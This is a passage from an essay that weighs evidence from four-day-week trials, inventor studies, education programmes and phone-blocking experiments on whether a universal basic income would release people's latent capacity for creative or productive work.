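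Retirees and men outside the labour force watch more television than people with jobs, which is evidence against the idea that people watch it mainly to recover from work. Many people without jobs are ill, poor or depressed, however, and this may drain their energy as much as a job would. That is a good explanation for the men, many of whom are in pain, but a weaker one for people in their late sixties, many of whom are in fair health and have a secure pension.

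Russell would also have objected to the test, because he wanted a four-hour workday and never claimed that people with no work would be active. He thought four hours of work would be "enough to make leisure delightful, but not enough to produce exhaustion". People who work shorter hours for the same pay are closer to what he had in mind, and they are usually neither poor nor too ill to work.

Employees in trials of the four-day week are such people. 4 Day Week Global's *Assessing global trials of reduced work time with no reduction in pay* (2023) covers the organisation's first two trials, in which 33 companies, mostly in the United States and Ireland, cut working hours for six months without cutting pay. The researchers surveyed employees before and after, and 495 answered both times. Their average working week fell from 40.8 hours to 34.8.

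Average fatigue fell from 2.63 to 2.26 on a scale from 1 (never tired) to 4 (tired every day), and half of the employees said they were less often too tired to do household jobs. But average hobby time rose by only 25 minutes a week, from 3.36 hours to 3.77. That increase is about 7 percent of the six hours employees no longer worked. Hobby time rose for 46 percent of employees and fell for 22 percent.

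So rested people seem to do a little more of what they enjoy, which is much less than Russell hoped. The researchers think the 25-minute rise is an underestimate, because employees chose from broad bands such as three to five hours, which can hide small changes. But it could also be an overestimate, because the trials had no comparison group and began in February and April, so longer days and better weather may have contributed. "Hobbies" could also mean anything from painting to collecting stamps.

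### A whole day off

Free time often comes in short stretches, such as the half-hour before dinner or the gap between two bus journeys. A painter who needs an hour to set up and get going cannot do much with six half-hours, but could finish something in a free afternoon. If scattered time is what holds people back, a whole free day each week should lead to more serious projects.

About halfway through the trials, the researchers asked employees to fill in a diary of their most recent day off, from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. There were 586 replies.

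| Activity on the day off | Hours |
|---|---|
| Leisure | 4.9 |
| Housework and caring | 3.5 |
| Personal maintenance, such as washing and eating | 2.6 |
| Main job | 1.0 |
| Travel between activities | 0.4 |
| Education | 0.2 |
| Volunteering | 0.1 |
| Other paid work | 0.1 |
| Other activities | 2.2 |

Education, volunteering and other paid work add up to about 24 minutes. Even if the whole 25-minute rise in hobbies happened on the day off and was spent making things, the total would be about 49 minutes, or 5 percent of the 15 hours.

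However, looking only at the day off is misleading because people move chores into it. The surveys found no change in the hours people spent each week on housework, cooking or caring, so the 3.5 hours in the diary must largely be work they would otherwise have done in the evening or at the weekend. Over the whole week, employees gained about seven hours, six from working less and one from commuting less. They spent about 25 more minutes on hobbies, 24 on exercise and 9 on volunteering. That leaves about six hours for activities that the weekly questions did not cover, such as sleep, television, seeing friends and travel. Some people may have studied in that time, but the 12 minutes of education on the day off suggest that few did.

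These employees should have been good candidates to use their time productively. Almost three-quarters had a degree, and more than a third were computing professionals. In American time diaries, educated workers watch less television and study more than others.

In a larger British trial in 2022, 61 companies cut the average week from 38 hours to 34. Researchers interviewed staff about what they did with the extra day, and by far the most common answer was "life admin", such as shopping, medical appointments and repairs, according to Autonomy's *The UK's four-day week pilot*. This left the weekend free for other things. After three or four months, few people had taken up an entirely new activity, but most were spending more time on things they already enjoyed, such as playing music, painting, cooking or watching television. A small number were studying for professional qualifications.

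The Independent's *Four-day week workers enjoy hiking, horse riding and more quality family time* describes an exception, a man who used his Fridays to learn carpentry and built a small shed in his garden. He had loved carpentry as a child, so the free day let him develop a capacity he already had. The interviews suggest he was unusual. Autonomy's *The UK's four-day week pilot one year on* (2024) reports that a year after the British trial, people were still using the day for caring, hobbies and chores.

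Some people used the time to earn money. University of Birmingham researchers interviewed staff and managers at British organisations with a four-day week, several of whom had side businesses or other paid work. One manager said, "People will start their own business with the extra time", according to Workplace Insight's *Employees on a four-day week use their extra day off for housework*. In the surveys for 4 Day Week Global, though, the share of employees with a second job stayed at about 24 percent. About 6 percent took one on during the trial, and slightly more gave one up. The surveys could miss some new ventures, because a social media channel that earns nothing yet might not count as a job.

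The trials do show that people wanted more time for hobbies. Before the British trial, 87 percent of employees said they would like to spend more time on them, and afterwards 54 percent did. In the other trials, the share fell from 84 to 60 percent. An average increase of only 25 minutes was enough to satisfy about a quarter of employees, so for them a shortage of time was a real but small obstacle. Those who still wished they did more had a free day each week, so something besides a lack of time was probably stopping them.

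All this evidence comes from companies that volunteered. The largest study, Fan, Schor and colleagues' *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being*, followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* notes that well-being was still high after 12 months, but that employees may have exaggerated the benefits in the hope of keeping the day off. Such employees would be more likely to exaggerate time spent on a course than time on the sofa, so the true gains in study and hobbies may be even smaller.

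One day off a week is also less free time than a full UBI might provide. Someone who gave up work entirely could train as a nurse, which nobody can do in one day a week.

### Inventors who never started

People may also lack skills, or may never have met anyone who does what they would be good at. The best evidence for this comes from *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, in which Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked patent records to tax records and followed people from childhood. Children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes, and early test scores explained relatively little of the gap, according to Equitable Growth's *Alex Bell et al.: Who becomes an inventor in America?*.

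Much of the rest seems to come from exposure to inventors. Children who grew up in a family or neighbourhood with many inventors in one field were more likely to invent in that field. Good schools or rich parents would help a child in every field, so they cannot easily explain why a child who grew up around medical-device inventors would patent medical devices and not software. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if they grew up around women who did, while male inventors had no such effect. Bell and colleagues think role models or networks are the most likely explanation.

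They call the missing inventors "lost Einsteins". To see whether these people would have produced anything important, the economists looked at the most successful inventors. Women and people from poor families were as under-represented among them as among inventors in general. If poor children simply faced greater obstacles than rich ones, and everyone knew roughly how good their ideas were, those with brilliant ideas would still go ahead because the reward would be worth the effort. Only those with modest ideas would give up, so poor children would be rare among ordinary inventors but fairly common among great ones. The finding therefore suggests that many of the missing inventors never considered inventing at all.

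The strongest evidence of untapped ability comes from "Who Becomes an Inventor in America?", which estimates that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from low-income families invented at the same rate as white men from high-income families.

But even among children from the richest 1 percent of families, only about eight in 1,000 went on to hold a patent, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 from the poorer half. If every child reached the higher rate, more than 99 percent would still never hold a patent. A patent is a high bar, and people who never get one may still write songs or run a shop. Even so, these results are much better evidence that the productive minority would grow than that most people would create.

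They also offer less support for cash as the remedy. In a model that Bell and colleagues fitted to their results, exposing more children to innovation could increase the number of inventions more than raising the financial rewards for inventing, for instance through lower taxes. A UBI differs from those rewards because it does not depend on success, and it might let some families move to places with more inventors. But families who stayed in a town without engineers would still have none nearby, even with $1,000 a month.

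### Classes, advisers and deadlines

Jahoda argued after studying Marienthal that a job also gives people structure and company. The writer Andy Spence argues in *The Future of Leisure* (2026) that free time becomes real leisure only when something provides structure, income and status. A UBI would provide the income. If a lack of structure and company holds people back, a programme that supplies both should change what they do, even if their pay and free time stay the same.

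Several randomised trials suggest that people are capable of more than their low-effort leisure shows. In 2014 the psychologist Denise Park and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 200 Americans aged 60 to 90. They assigned some to learn quilting, digital photography or both, with a teacher and a group, for about 15 hours a week, or over two hours a day, for three months. People kept it up, and their memory improved compared with that of people who spent the same time on undemanding activities. Americans aged 65 to 74 average about two minutes a day on education. So at least some retirees can learn a demanding skill, and the time they usually spend on study is a poor measure of that ability.

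The experiment shows that people have the ability, but not that they would choose to use it on a basic income. The participants had volunteered for a study that would take up much of their week, so they were probably keener than most people their age. The researchers also told them what to do, whereas a person on a basic income would have to choose a course, find it and keep going without anyone expecting them to turn up.

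Programmes for students come closer to that choice, because people can drop out at any time. The City University of New York's ASAP programme requires students on two-year degrees to study full-time. In return, they get frequent advising, tutoring, convenient timetables, help with fees, and free textbooks and public transport. In a randomised trial of low-income students who needed remedial classes, 40 percent of those in ASAP graduated within three years, compared with 22 percent of the control group. ASAP cost about $16,000 more per student than ordinary teaching, less than half of what the OpenResearch trial paid each recipient over three years. Recipients in that trial were no more likely than its control group to complete a degree. The comparison is rough, since everyone in the ASAP trial had already enrolled in college.

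ASAP combined money with support, so its results cannot show which one mattered. A trial at a community college in Fort Worth, Texas, tested money with and without support. The economists William Evans, Melissa Kearney and two colleagues randomly offered some low-income students small emergency grants and a social worker who helped them with problems at home and at college. Others could get only the grants, and a control group got neither. In 2020 they reported that the combination helped students stay enrolled and finish their degrees, especially women, while the grants alone had no detectable effect. These grants were far smaller than a UBI, and a student whose UBI let them stop working night shifts might not need a social worker. Still, the trial suggests that money does not automatically replace support.

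The support also has to be substantial. René Kizilcec and colleagues tested short prompts in nearly 250 free online courses with about 250,000 students. Asking students to plan when they would study made them more active in the first few weeks but no more likely to finish.

These trials support the idea that people have latent capacity, because quite ordinary help had large effects, but they give less support to the idea that a UBI would release it. They suggest that a government with a fixed budget would do more for learning by paying for advisers, workshops and evening classes than by giving people cash. A UBI could still help indirectly, by giving people time to teach each other or to run a choir.

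### Getting people off their phones

Companies design apps to hold people's attention, so people may spend more time on them than they want to. If so, people should return to other activities when the apps become harder to use.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the Facebook experiment described earlier, also reports that leaving the site for four weeks made people somewhat happier. They valued Facebook less afterwards and were still using it less long after the experiment ended. This makes it harder to infer what people want from what they do, because four weeks away changed what they chose. But part of the freed time went to television, which is just as much a problem for optimists about how people would use free time.

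In another experiment, Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to measure how much social media use people would rather avoid. They recruited about 2,000 smartphone users, paid some of them to cut their use and let others set limits on their own phones. Both groups cut back, and the paid group kept using their phones less after the payments stopped. The economists estimated in 2022 that problems with self-control caused 31 percent of social media use, so by their estimate more than two-thirds would remain even if people had perfect self-control.

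Blocking all mobile internet had a broader effect. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada. Participants agreed to install an app that blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks, leaving only calls and texts. They could still go online on a computer. Half started immediately, and the others waited two weeks as a control group.

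The first group's phone use fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, while the control group's barely changed. Unlike people who left Facebook, participants did not replace the phone with television. They said they spent less time than usual on television, news, films and YouTube on any device, and more on a group of activities that included seeing people in person, exercise, being outdoors, hobbies and reading books. They also slept a little longer. The results may differ because losing mobile internet removes more easy entertainment than losing Facebook, since people without Facebook can still open other apps.

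This is the best evidence that the design of entertainment affects how people spend their time, but it is unclear how many of the 153 minutes went to making or learning things. Participants answered on a scale from "a lot less" to "a lot more" than usual, which can't be converted into minutes. The researchers also grouped hobbies and books with socialising and exercise, so the rise could be mostly walks with friends.

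Participants also became better at sustaining attention. They took a test in which photographs faded into one another, and had to press a key for every city but not for mountains. Their accuracy rose by about as much as people normally lose in ten years of ageing, while the control group did not improve. Sustained attention is useful for almost any difficult project, so in this case better conditions seem to have increased what people were capable of.

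The people in this study were unusual, however, because 83 percent were clearly motivated at the start to use their phones less. Even so, only 57 percent set up the block, and about a quarter kept it on for at least ten of the 14 days. Phone use rose again to 265 minutes a day once the first group could go back online. People may find it very hard to do without their phones even when they want to.

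Smaller changes may be easier to keep up. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which people either gave up their phones for a week or used them for an hour less each day. Both groups felt better, but those who had only cut down had larger and more stable gains four months later. Having something else to do may also help. In *Engaging in physical activity instead of (over)using the smartphone*, people who cut their phone use by an hour a day and exercised for an extra half-hour seemed to crave their phones less at first than those who only cut phone use.

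A UBI would not change any of these designs. If it gave people more free time, it would also give companies more hours to compete for, as Spence warns. Limiting addictive design would need separate laws, which could help people with or without a UBI.

### Habits and other people

The experiments so far lasted between one week and three years, and habits may take longer to change, as Keynes thought. People also copy each other. A man who spends his free Wednesday learning to draw may feel odd if everyone he knows is at work, but might not if half the adults in his town are doing something similar. On this view, people can't show what they are capable of until others change with them.

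An experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues partly supports this. They asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was about $59 if other students kept using it. But on average they would pay $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, give it up. Many students used an app they wished did not exist, because quitting on their own would cut them off from their friends. Their use of TikTok was therefore a poor guide to what they would choose if everyone could quit together. The study did not measure what they would have done with the time.

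In spring 2023 the Spanish city of Valencia moved local holidays to four consecutive Mondays, which gave about 360,000 workers the same extra day off, according to the World Economic Forum's *Four-day work week trial in Spain leads to healthier workers, less pollution* (2023). Lincoln Daily News' *Four-day work week boosts Spanish workers' health, pilot program shows* reported that many said they were more likely to read, study, watch films or pursue hobbies such as photography, music and painting. The list mixes creative work with ordinary entertainment, and the report doesn't include the hours spent on each. Smokers and drinkers also smoked and drank more. A shared holiday can lead people to do more of whatever they like doing together, including drinking.

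Iceland's change has lasted longer. After trials of shorter hours, 86 percent of the working population had moved to a shorter week or gained the right to one, according to Quartz's *More time for oneself*. In interviews, people said they had more time for hobbies, exercise and family. But the reductions were only a few hours a week, and interviews with satisfied workers cannot show how the average person spent the extra time.

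Norway is harder to explain this way. Norwegians had four decades to get used to their extra free time, and the whole society changed together, yet they spent most of the extra time watching television. Defenders can reply that television improved a great deal over those years, and that Norwegians still expected each other to have full-time jobs. Neither reply is unreasonable, but each added qualification makes the explanation less useful for predicting how people would spend their free time.

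Changing norms could also discourage productive use. If people study or start businesses partly because their friends are ambitious, they might do less of both when many of their friends have stopped working. No pilot can show which effect would be larger, because none has paid everyone in a rich country enough to live on for decades. The closest example is the Cherokee dividend, under which the poorest children stayed in school about a year longer. This suggests that growing up with the money matters more than receiving it at 35, though those children were not adults choosing what to do with free time.

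### A claim that could fail

Critics object that believers in latent capacity can always blame low-effort leisure on another missing condition. If people with free evenings watch television, they must be tired. If rested people watch it too, they must need a whole free day, a teacher, fewer phone distractions, or a different society. If no condition would ever reveal the capacity, there is no reason to believe in it or to spend public money on releasing it.

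Santens's claim that any use of time might one day prove valuable cannot be disproved, because however long a heavy viewer goes without making a film, they could still make one next year. The claim may be a good reason to be tolerant of how other people live, but it cannot support a prediction about a UBI.

Evidence could show any of the explanations in this section to be false. People in the trials showed some latent capacity, most clearly when they got teachers and advisers, which gives the general idea some support. The disputed claim is that most people have a lot of latent capacity and that a UBI would release it. To make that claim testable, supporters would have to say beforehand which conditions they think are enough, how long people need and how much change they expect.

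For example, a supporter might predict that if everyone in a town had a living income for 15 years, with free classes and workshops nearby, the typical adult would spend at least an extra half-hour a day making or learning things. The prediction should concern the typical adult because a few enthusiasts spending eight hours a day could raise the average. If diaries from that town showed a gain of five minutes over similar towns, and the margin of error excluded half an hour, the claim would be wrong for those conditions. A supporter could still argue that the payments should have started in childhood, and test that next, but each failed prediction should make them less confident that most people have a large untapped capacity.

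The same rule applies to critics who say that most people will always choose leisure. A gain of half an hour or more for the typical adult that lasted for years after the novelty wore off would be strong evidence against their view.
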